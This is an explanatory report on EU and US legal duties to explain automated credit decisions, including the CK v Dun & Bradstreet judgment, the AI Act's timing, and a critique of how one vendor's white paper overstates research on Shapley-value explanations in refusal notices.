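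The leading case on what a company must explain is *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). According to the 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had found her credit standing too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough. Vienna's city authorities still refused to enforce the ruling, saying the company had already complied, although it had disclosed nothing further.

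CK went back to court, and the court appointed an expert to work out what information she was entitled to. The expert's list included her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores the same rule had produced over the surrounding year, so that CK could check the answer. There was good reason to check, because the score the company had disclosed to her indicated very good credit, which didn't fit the refusal.

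*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment of 27 February 2025, states that a company assessing someone's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm does not count as a concise and intelligible explanation. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A national law can't automatically rule out access when a trade secret is at stake, as Austria's did.

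The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, though the Court doesn't use that term. A company has not complied if its account of its scoring is clear but wrong, or correct but impossible for its customer to follow. The expert's formula would have been faithful to the scoring system, but of little use to most customers on its own. "Equal weighting" was easy to read, but CK could learn almost nothing from it.

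The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest something similar for ordinary consumers. In their example, a mortgage applicant learns that the bank would have approved the loan if their average debt had been 15% lower. The Court said only that such an explanation "could" be appropriate, so a vendor who advertised counterfactuals as an EU legal requirement would overstate the judgment. A vendor of Shapley values has a different problem, because customers can't learn from those values what would have changed the result, as the zero for the credit limit in the earlier lender example showed.

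### Consumer credit since November 2026

The GDPR right applies only to solely automated decisions, so a lender whose staff genuinely review each application may fall outside it. The right in Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. EU countries must apply their national laws implementing the directive from 20 November 2026.

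A consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, which has three parts. The lender must give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can give their point of view. They can also ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

Explanation software could help with the first of these. It can't assess an applicant's claim that the missed payment was the bank's mistake, or reconsider the loan. A lender that buys the software but has nobody with the authority to change a decision will still be breaking the law.

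### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves most of its requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III to the Act lists the uses that qualify, including recruitment and education. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, notes that the list also covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud.

Article 13 requires the *provider*, which develops or markets the system, to design it so that the *deployer*, the organisation using it, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The words "where applicable" allow for a system with no explanation feature. The article gives no rights to people affected by the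 output, such as a refused applicant.

Under Article 14, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system while it is in use to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too readily, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system. The article mentions interpretation tools as an example of what may help them interpret the output, but does not treat these tools as a substitute for the power to overrule it.

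Article 86 of the AI Act is the only one of the three that gives rights to the person affected by a decision. It entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies to nearly all the uses in Annex III, provided that the decision has legal or similarly significant effects which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be solely automated.

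Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that this makes Article 86 secondary to the GDPR. In consumer credit, the new directive now covers much of what the GDPR does not. Article 86 will probably matter most outside consumer credit, for example when a recruiter rejects a candidate after looking at an AI ranking.

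BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues for a generous reading of Article 86. One of its headings states that the GDPR's definition of the right applies to the AI Act. The supporting argument is reasonable, since both laws call for "meaningful" information and in both the person needs it to challenge a decision. But *CK* was a GDPR case and the Court did not rule on Article 86, so the heading overstates the point. BEUC also wants companies to explain decisions without waiting for a request, which Article 86 doesn't require and which BEUC presents as a recommendation for future guidelines.

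*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the first three sections of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 13 and 14. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys and medical devices. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

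Article 86 is in a different chapter, which kept its original date of 2 August 2026. A consumer manual on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), had told readers to expect the right from that day. On paper, then, it already applies. Two other provisions make it doubtful that anyone can use it yet:

- The rules that class Annex III systems as high-risk are among those postponed, as FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. (FPF, the Future of Privacy Forum, is a think tank.) Article 86 gives rights only against users of high-risk systems, and until December 2027 no rule in force puts a credit-scoring system in that class.
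- Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act generally applies to operators of a high-risk system that was already on the market before the postponed date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Every system in use today was on the market before that date.

Article 86 probably has little or no practical effect before 2 December 2027. A claimant could reply that it refers to systems "listed in Annex III", that the list already exists, and that lawmakers could have postponed the article but didn't. That reply has some force, but it doesn't address Article 111(2).

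Even after the deadline, many systems may not be covered. According to the regulation's preamble, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can go on selling the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design doesn't change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor who tells a bank today that Article 86 applies has the date right, but the bank's customers probably can't rely on the article yet.

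### Specific reasons in US credit law

US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before companies sold AI explanations. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must send an *adverse action notice*, which either states the specific reasons or tells the applicant how to request them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score.

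The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, which resembles the European Court's phrase "actually applied". The American duty is otherwise lighter, because the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or what the applicant could change. A notice can just read "length of residence". The commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

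The commentary comes closer than any of the European rules to describing a method. For a points-based scoring system, it gives two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Either way, the lender reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

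These comparison groups work like the baselines in a Shapley calculation, and the choice between them can change which factor has the largest shortfall. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for payment history and 30 for time at their address. Applicants who only just passed averaged 35 and 40, so the larger shortfall is in payment history (15 points against 10). All applicants together averaged 40 and 55, so the larger shortfall is in time at address (25 points against 20). Under the law, the lender can give either as the first reason. The law therefore allows for some of the disagreement between explanation methods that researchers worry about, as long as the lender really used the factors it gives.

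In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in Circular 2022-03, which said that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders and vendors lost an official statement of how the agency read the law, but the Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons.

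In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB said that a lender can't tick the nearest item on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms if the real reason is something else. For instance, a lender that cuts a customer's credit because of particular purchases may need to give a more specific reason than "purchasing history". This main point follows from Regulation B itself, which binds lenders directly, whatever weight the circular carries as guidance. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed changes to Regulation B's provisions on discrimination and special credit programmes, but not to the duty to give reasons.

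### Banks' own models, and California

US bank supervisors also publish guidance on managing the risks of models, and vendors of explanation tools have an interest in citing it. The Federal Reserve issued the current version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), with two other agencies on 17 April 2026. It replaces guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

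SR 26-2 doesn't bind banks as Regulation B does. The agencies state that it sets no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank for not following it, although they may still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. They mention explanation methods only in passing, suggesting that "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be more practical when the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate. A vendor could fairly write that its tool supports the kind of validation SR 26-2 describes, but it would be false to write that SR 26-2 requires the tool.

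SR 26-2 covers conventional AI models but not generative AI, such as chatbots, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies describe both as novel and rapidly evolving, and leave each bank to decide on suitable controls. A vendor of explanations for language models therefore can't claim that the guidance covers its product. When a bank buys a model that is within scope, the agencies accept that the bank may never see the code, data or methodology. They still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and the data behind it, and to check its performance.

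Canada's Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI models at all federally regulated financial institutions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared six sets of guidance in 2025, and only E-23, then still a draft, explicitly expected validators to check that the relevant people could understand the model.

New regulations under California's privacy law let consumers ask a business about the logic of an automated system and how the business used its output in their case. The regulations apply to businesses that use automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in important decisions about people, including decisions on lending, housing and employment. These businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. They can withhold trade secrets, and the privacy law exempts much of the customer data that banks hold because federal law already covers it.

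### From "explainable" to "compliant"

A vendor might summarise all this for a customer in three sentences: "The law requires explainability. Our tool produces explanations. So our tool makes you compliant." The conclusion doesn't follow unless two further premises are true. The full argument runs:

1. The law requires the customer to have explanations.
2. The tool produces explanations.
3. They are the kind of explanation that the law requires.
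4. Having them is all that the law requires.

The tool probably produces explanations, in the sense of accounts of a model's output. But "explanation" means something different in each law, and the short version of the argument leaves this out. The table shows where the argument most clearly fails under each rule. In several rows, more than one premise is doubtful.

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | Premise that fails | Why |
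|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person, on request | It is the right kind | It must be intelligible to that person and describe the procedure actually applied |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The consumer, on request | Having it is enough | The consumer can also put their case and ask for a review |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | Having it is enough | The provider must also give instructions covering accuracy and risks |
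| AI Act, Article 14 | Staff overseeing the system | Having it is enough | Staff must also be able to overrule or stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person, on request | It is the right kind | It must cover the decision and the AI's role in it, as well as the output |
| Regulation B | The refused applicant | It is the right kind | The reasons must be the principal ones behind the refusal |
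| SR 26-2 | The bank's own staff | The law requires it | The guidance is not binding |
| Guideline E-23 | The institution's own staff | Having it is enough | The institution must manage the model's risks throughout its life |
| California's regulations | The consumer, on request | Having it is enough | The business must also give notice before using the system |

Regulation B requires a lender to explain its decision, and a tool that explains only the lender's AI model can give the wrong reason even if it describes the model perfectly. Suppose the lender's software automatically rejects anyone who already applied within the past 30 days, and then runs the model. The tool might correctly list high debt as the main factor in an applicant's score. But if the applicant was rejected under the 30-day rule, a notice that gives debt as the reason is wrong.

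A vendor can still support a narrower claim. For a points-based scorecard, it could run its tool alongside one of the two methods in the Regulation B commentary and report how often the reasons match on the lender's own applications. A high match rate would be good evidence that the tool picks acceptable reasons for that scorecard. A neural network doesn't award points factor by factor, so the vendor would need another way to show that the reasons are accurate. In both cases, the lender remains responsible for the notice.

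### Shapley values and LIME in official guidance

The laws do not require a particular method, but some official guidance mentions specific ones. The most direct example is the 2025 paper on AI from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which, as noted earlier, cautiously suggests Shapley values or LIME. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, such tools could be a condition of using a complex system, and would illustrate how different variables influence the outcome, "enhancing transparency and trust".

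Besides advising insurers to consider simpler models, the insurance supervisors say an insurer could limit a complex model to challenging and fine-tuning a traditional one. If an insurer can't explain a system as well as it would like, they say it should add other safeguards, such as human oversight, and document them. They also say the depth of explanation should suit the audience, so an auditor would get more technical detail than a policyholder.

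With those qualifications, the guidance overstates the research very little. The word "trust" is the weakest part, since a tool can increase people's trust without giving them better reason for it. The greater risk is that people will overstate the guidance when they quote it. For example, "The international insurance supervisors recommend Shapley values" presents an option as a recommendation and leaves out the advice to consider a simpler model.

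Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also list the tools' limits. Most are the problems with faithfulness, stability and testing that researchers report, but they add that an explanation may not hold for a wider population. Anyone who cites the paper in support of a tool ought to mention these limits, and should not write "the BIS says", because the paper carries a notice that its views are the authors' alone.

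Policy documents are often vaguer than this. In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) reviewed official communications, regulations and standards from the EU, the US and the UK, and found that many relied on coarse notions of what an explanation is. They suggest this is because officials see explanation mainly as a way to manage risk, and because researchers haven't agreed on what makes an explanation valid. Among other things, they recommend that policymakers pay more attention to whether explanations are feasible and usable, and make clear who is accountable for them. Their review predates the final AI Act and the *CK* judgment, both of which are more specific about who must explain what to whom.

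For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues showed legal experts tool-generated explanations of a credit decision and asked about them in a questionnaire and follow-up interviews, with the GDPR in mind. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They also raised a conflict of interest, since the company that chooses the explanation may not want to give the customer grounds for a complaint. This was a qualitative study of one credit example, so it can't show that the tools break the law, but it is evidence against assuming that a standard explanation will satisfy a lawyer.

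### Why regulators keep the wording flexible

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give several reasons for regulators not to name an approved explanation method and set a pass mark, although doing so would be simpler for buyers. Customers, directors and supervisors need different explanations. The techniques are still developing, so a rule that named one could soon be out of date. A strict requirement to trace every output back to its inputs would also exclude all deep neural networks, including some that assess risk better than the alternatives and might benefit customers.

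Existing rules can also work against hard-to-explain models in less obvious ways. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that a model nobody can explain tends to get a higher risk rating, which brings stricter demands for explanation. They also cite a 2024 report by two Dutch financial authorities on the rules for calculating how much capital a bank must hold. Those rules require "plausible and intuitive" results, but an AI model can produce a counterintuitive estimate that is more accurate. To comply, a bank could choose a less accurate model because its results seem more plausible.

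Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would rather accept some loss of explainability where a model performs better, and limit the possible damage by other means. For capital calculations, supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or set a floor on the capital requirement a bank's model can produce. A floor works even if no one can explain the model, but it doesn't give refused applicants the reason they need.

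Flexible wording lets vendors write their own definition of "explainable" and then meet it. Supervisors can limit this by testing what firms tell them. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, looked more closely at explainability when a firm had to justify its decisions to clients, investors or others. It examined what drove the AI application's results and how it behaved under different conditions. A bank can't pass such an examination just by producing a chart of Shapley values, because the examiner can change the inputs and check whether the results change as the chart implies.

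## Shapley values in credit refusals: one claim followed from paper to notice

When a US lender refuses a credit application, somebody has to work out the principal reasons, and several companies sell software to do this. One of them, Zest AI, builds machine learning models for lenders and explains their scores with methods derived from Shapley values. In its white paper *Model Explainability—Re-explained* (2025), Zest AI cites three research papers as proof that the methods are accurate, so anyone can follow the claim from the research to the letter that a refused applicant receives.

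### What the three papers found

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced *integrated gradients*, a feature attribution method for neural networks. The method starts from a baseline, such as an all-black image, and changes it in small steps into the real input. At each step it measures how sensitive the output is to each input feature. The explanation consists of the total for each feature across all the steps.

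Sundararajan and colleagues defended the method with axioms, which are properties that a good attribution should have. Under one axiom, two networks that always give the same outputs must get the same explanations. They relied on axioms because every experiment they could think of failed to separate a faulty explanation from a faulty model or from unnatural test data. Their examples from image recognition, text and chemistry illustrate what the method produces but include no accuracy score and no lending data.

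The paper isn't mainly about Shapley values either, although its method, integrated gradients, corresponds to a related cost-sharing rule called Aumann-Shapley. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the ordinary Shapley method as an alternative and show that the two can disagree. For a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley method splits it equally. They call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". They also suspect that the Shapley method may produce misleading results on neural networks, because it mixes values from the real case and the baseline and may create inputs unlike anything in the training data.

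Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's claim that integrated gradients is the only method with certain properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provides new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They grouped six existing methods, including LIME, into one class of methods that explain a prediction as a list of numbers adding up to roughly the model's output. They proved that Shapley values are the only member of this class with three properties. One of these, *local accuracy*, requires the numbers to add up to exactly the model's output.

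Their experiments were small. They compared how quickly different methods reached a stable answer, tested some explanations on images of handwritten digits, and told people short stories about simple models. In one story, three men win money according to the best score any of them achieves, and 52 people said how they would divide the credit. Another 30 did the same for a sickness score based on fever and cough. SHAP matched the most common answers better than LIME and one other method did. This is evidence that SHAP divides credit in simple models roughly as people do, but none of the experiments tested it on loans.

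Lundberg, Erion and colleagues provided much stronger evidence in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which appeared in a journal in 2020. They found a fast way to compute exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees, a type that is popular in finance. They tested it against other explanation methods on 21 measures, using data on kidney patients and two artificial datasets, and it performed best overall. Its explanations also matched people's in 12 simple scenarios. The paper's three real datasets were all medical.

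### What changed in the white paper

Zest AI writes that the two 2017 papers "validated the methods as being accurate". To support this, it quotes Sundararajan and colleagues' statement that integrated gradients applies to many deep networks and has "a strong theoretical justification", but it replaces integrated gradients with "Shapley's methods". It also quotes Lundberg and Lee's finding of "better consistency with human intuition than previous approaches", then restates it as proof that the explanations are "accurate and intuitive", although a method can be better than earlier ones without being accurate.

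The table applies the five shifts to the claim as a whole. An arrow marks a stronger claim.

| | Research papers | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| What it is about | How a model's output differs from a baseline output | How models "make decisions", and why a lender refused someone ↑ |
| How widely it holds | Integrated gradients for neural networks, exact SHAP values for trees | Machine learning models in general ↑ |
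| How certain it is | Satisfies certain axioms, and does better than named rivals | "Accurate", and "the only defensible way" ↑ |
| Who understands it | People in small studies divided credit much as SHAP did | "Intuitive", with no particular reader in mind ↑ |
| What use it supports | Debugging, medical research | Notices that the law requires ↑ |

The word "only" probably comes from Lundberg and Lee's theorem that Shapley values are the only method within one class to have three chosen properties. Zest AI omits the class and the properties, which leaves a claim that every other way of explaining a machine learning model is indefensible. The commentary on Regulation B contradicts this, at least for lenders, because it accepts other ways of choosing reasons.

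Zest AI also writes that several later studies have "further validated" the findings. None of its footnotes cites the critical research, such as the impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues. In one place it attributes the 2020 paper to *Nature*, though a footnote correctly names *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

New evidence could justify some of these shifts, and Zest AI offers some for the use of Shapley values in refusal notices. But the statement about the 2017 papers is a claim about what those papers contain, so new evidence can't justify it.

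### Approximating the model, choosing a baseline, grouping the inputs

In its 2022 circular, since withdrawn, the CFPB warned lenders about explanations that approximate models. Zest AI agrees and applies the warning to LIME, which explains a simpler approximation of the model. Zest AI describes its own methods as "assuredly not based on model approximations".

This is right in a narrow sense. A Shapley calculation runs the lender's own model on altered versions of the applicant's record, and for tree models the result can be exact. Integrated gradients also uses the original neural network rather than a simpler substitute, but its arithmetic is approximate because the software replaces a continuous sum with a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of that sum.

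However, one of the quotations Zest AI uses to show that the method doesn't approximate is poorly chosen. The phrase about "directly" measuring "local feature interaction effects", from the 2020 paper by Lundberg and colleagues, describes a separate technique for measuring how pairs of inputs act together. Zest AI also quotes the paper's passage on exact Shapley values, which does support the point.

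The list of numbers is also a simplified account of the model. Lundberg and Lee define an explanation model as "any interpretable approximation of the original model" and apply this definition to both SHAP and LIME. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) calls Shapley explainers "the clearest of all" and then gives the same definition.

In the earlier example of the hypothetical lender, the Shapley values of 25 for the missed payment and 35 for the nearly full credit card look like points, but an applicant with only the missed payment scores 10, and one with only the nearly full card scores 20. The values still satisfy local accuracy because they add up to the score of the applicant who has both problems. A lender who reads in a white paper that a method has "theoretical guarantees of local accuracy" could easily think the guarantee covers more than this sum.

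Even when Shapley values are calculated exactly, someone has to choose the baseline. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example from simulated credit files, in which an applicant has a recent serious delinquency and is using 53% of their available credit. The delinquency contributes most to the gap in scores when the applicant is compared with a broad sample of people who only just passed. When the comparison is with people who only just passed and had similar delinquency histories, credit use contributes most, because those people were using only 27% on average.

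Zest AI criticises Sudjianto by name, among other advocates of interpretable models, so he isn't neutral. But the example doesn't depend on his views about models, and the Regulation B commentary itself allows more than one comparison group. Zest AI answers the CFPB's warning without discussing the baseline.

The lender also has to turn hundreds of inputs into about four reasons. A model might have separate inputs for late payments in the last 30, 60 and 90 days, which all appear in the notice as "recent delinquencies". The lender can combine these inputs in more than one way, and the choice can change the main reason.

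Suppose a model adds 60 points of risk only if three things are all true: a payment is 30 days late, another is 60 days late, and the applicant's credit card is nearly full. It adds a separate 35 points for many recent credit applications. An applicant with all four problems gets these Shapley values:

| | Late payments as two inputs, values added | Late payments as one input |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 20 + 20 = **40** | 30 |
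| Nearly full card | 20 | 30 |
| Recent applications | 35 | **35** |
| Total | 95 | 95 |

Both columns are exact, and both use a person with none of the problems as the baseline. The notice would list late payments as the main reason under one method and recent applications under the other. Sudjianto and Burakov recommend keeping inputs together when one determines another. They treat a card's balance, limit and percentage used as a single block, because changing only one would create a record no applicant could have. The rule is sensible, but it won't settle every case, and no Shapley theorem determines which inputs belong together.

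### The FinRegLab and Stanford study

The best independent evidence on credit comes from Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. They worked at Stanford with FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and their funders included JPMorgan Chase and a centre run by Mastercard. Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers also ran open-source tools. They published the companies' results under code names, so readers can't tell which are Zest AI's.

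The researchers built four models to predict credit card default, using real records from a large US credit bureau. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and a small neural network each used 44 inputs. A larger neural network and a model made of many decision trees used all 652. The researchers then chose 3,000 applicants who would have been refused because the tree model estimated their risk of default at above 10%. For each applicant and model, tools from five companies and four open-source tools each identified the four inputs that contributed most to the refusal.

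Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and Spiess used two indirect tests of what they call fidelity:

- *Similar applicants.* They looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse that person too.
- *Changed inputs.* They improved the four named inputs where they could and ran the model again. If those inputs matter, the predicted risk of default should fall.

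For comparison, they ran both tests on four inputs chosen at random. The table gives averages. A lower percentage is better, and so is a larger fall in risk.

| | Larger models: similar applicants approved | Larger models: change in risk | Logistic regression: similar applicants approved | Logistic regression: change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by positive values (4 tools) | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
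| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random inputs | 33% | 0 | 27% | +1 point |

On the larger models, the SHAP tools in the table did far better than LIME, which was barely better than chance. These tools listed the inputs that had raised the applicant's risk the most. Two other SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their effect, whether they counted for or against the applicant. The worse of these let through 24% of similar applicants, probably because its reasons for refusal included inputs that had helped the applicant. A buyer who asks only whether a product "uses SHAP" could end up with either kind.

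On the logistic regression, the two tests disagree. SHAP did better on similar applicants, but LIME did better on changed inputs and took first place. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. Another deletes those inputs and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose a bankruptcy or a missed payment is enough for a refusal, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the missed payment will pass when the tester keeps that input and fail when the tester deletes it.

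Shanklin and colleagues examine a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons in a credit refusal notice by their Shapley contributions. They conclude that the purpose and rules of these notices justify some of the choices in the procedure but leave others open. So a vendor that reports high fidelity also needs to explain why its fidelity test is suitable for these notices.

Blattner and Spiess also measured consistency, meaning how many of the four reasons two tools had in common. Pairs of the better SHAP tools shared 2.4 on average for the logistic regression and 1.8 for the larger models. Pairs of LIME tools shared 1.1 and 0.3 respectively. Two good tools explaining the same refusal by the same model could therefore give an applicant mostly different reasons.

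Blattner and Spiess write in their introduction that most of the disagreement among the better tools disappears once related inputs are grouped. Their figures support this only for the coarsest grouping, which sorts every input into one of four loan types. When they grouped inputs by the kind of information, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, the overlap for the larger models rose from 1.8 to just 2.3.

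The companies also had to find each applicant a realistic way to get approved within a year. For the logistic regression, they suggested an average of eight changes per person, which would have got 80% of applicants approved. For the tree model, they suggested an average of 62 changes, which would have got 36% approved. Many of the proposed changes were larger than any in the data. The changes had little in common with the reasons for refusal. For the larger models, typically one input out of four overlapped.

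No tool was best at every task. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), a shorter paper from the same project, describes how companies used explanations to try to make lending models fairer. Some companies recommended removing the inputs that contributed most to racial disparities, but this made the models less accurate without making them much fairer. Automated searches for a fairer model worked better, though the best search method depended on the model and the measure of fairness.

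### What the study supports

Zest AI reports the main result fairly, writing that "certain" Shapley-based approaches did well and others did not. It also acknowledges that the study neither used real lenders' models nor grouped inputs into reasons. The study is good evidence that a carefully built SHAP tool can identify inputs connected with a refusal, and that it suits complex credit models better than LIME. The 2017 papers showed neither of these things, so this part of Zest AI's claim rests on new evidence and isn't inflated.

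Zest AI goes too far when it adds that no other approach performed better on simple or complex models, because LIME did better on the logistic regression with changed inputs. The study also doesn't show that Shapley values are the only defensible method. Blattner and Spiess could compare tools only with one another and with simple benchmarks such as random choice, and they warn that they can't confirm whether the named inputs were the most important.

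The study didn't test the notices. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, so nobody could turn the results into the reasons that applicants read. The researchers also describe the companies' tools as versions of SHAP or LIME, and give no separate results for integrated gradients, which Zest AI uses to explain neural networks. Zest AI says its technology uses "proprietary extensions" of SHAP that keep the properties that matter. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it from the study's code-named results.

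### Zest AI's own test

Zest AI ran a further experiment to cover the step the study had left out. The experiment replaces all of a refused applicant's inputs behind one stated reason with values from approved borrowers, then reruns the model to produce a new list of reasons. The original reason passes if the score consistently improves and the reason drops out of the top five.

In the white paper's example, Marie gets a refusal letter with "Recent Delinquencies" as the top reason. Her predicted risk of default is 58%. Replacing her record of late payments with an approved borrower's lowers the risk to 27% and moves that reason down the list. Zest AI reports average results for eight reasons on one of its own lending models. The average improvement in score ranged from 15% for overdue collection accounts to 53% for the credit limit, and every reason fell by an average of at least five places.

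Testing whole reasons on a real lending model is a genuine addition to the evidence. It would catch a tool that gave reasons with no effect on the score. But the test is easy to pass, for several reasons:

- Approved borrowers tend to have better records on most things, so swapping in their values should usually improve the score. Zest AI doesn't report what happens with a reason chosen at random, or with reasons from another method.
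- The law requires the *principal* reasons. A fifth or sixth reason might pass just as easily as the top one, and the test doesn't check whether the tool left out something more important.
- Zest AI's own method produces both the original ranking and the new one. If the method exaggerated the importance of late payments, it would still move them down the list once they were gone.
- The results are averages for a single model. Zest AI gives neither the number of applicants nor the share of reasons that failed.

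The experiment also resembles "drop one", a method that Zest AI rejects elsewhere in the same white paper because it can't account for inputs that act together. Drop one removes an input, or moves it closer to other people's values, and measures the change in score. Zest AI's own test does much the same to one group of inputs at a time, so it can miss the same kind of problem when the inputs that act together belong to different groups.

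Zest AI concludes that the reasons in a notice based on its methods "are accurate". Its experiment supports only the narrower claim that, on one model, replacing the inputs behind a stated reason improved the score on average. Neither of the 2026 papers on credit explanations tests Zest AI's product, so the company's own experiment is still the main evidence about the finished notices.

### Using an interpretable model instead

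Some critics think lenders shouldn't need separate explanation methods such as Shapley values. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model completely, the model would be unnecessary. She also argued that for data with meaningful columns, such as credit records, well-built interpretable models are often about as accurate as complex ones.

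The hypothetical lender's Shapley values support her first argument, since they were wrong for anyone who had only one of the problems. It is less clear whether this matters for a notice, because the applicant needs the main reasons for their own refusal, and an explanation can get those right without describing how the model treats everyone else.

Zest AI replies that interpretable models need calculations after the fact too. Nobody can look at a formula with several dozen weighted inputs and see why a particular person was refused, because the reason also depends on how that person compares with others. This is a good point, since even a lender with a simple scorecard has to pick a comparison group.

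An additive model makes the calculation much less contentious. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value of an input is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. For a scorecard of this kind, that is the same as comparing the applicant's points with the average for all applicants, one of the two methods in the Regulation B commentary. Disagreements about how to divide joint effects arise only when the inputs interact.

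Simple models can mislead as well. Lundberg and colleagues simulated a health risk that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship more curved, a linear model began to give weight to irrelevant inputs, while a tree model performed better. This is a fair warning about fitting a straight line to curved data, but it is less relevant to Rudin's position, because interpretable models include additive models with curves.

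Zest AI writes that a more interpretable model "almost always means giving up significant accuracy", but cites no study. Blattner and Spiess report AUC, the probability that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random non-defaulter. The logistic regression had an AUC of 0.820 and the large tree model 0.871. The tree model also had nearly fifteen times as many inputs, so its higher AUC can't be attributed to lower interpretability alone.

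The same study contains a more useful comparison, which the researchers don't highlight. One company built a model with just 20 inputs, designed to be easier to interpret. Its result appears under a code name, but the lowest AUC among the six company models was 0.844, so this model was at most 0.027 behind the best in the study. The company didn't disclose its method, so outsiders can't judge how interpretable the model was, and a gap of that size could still matter to a large lender. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with "almost always".

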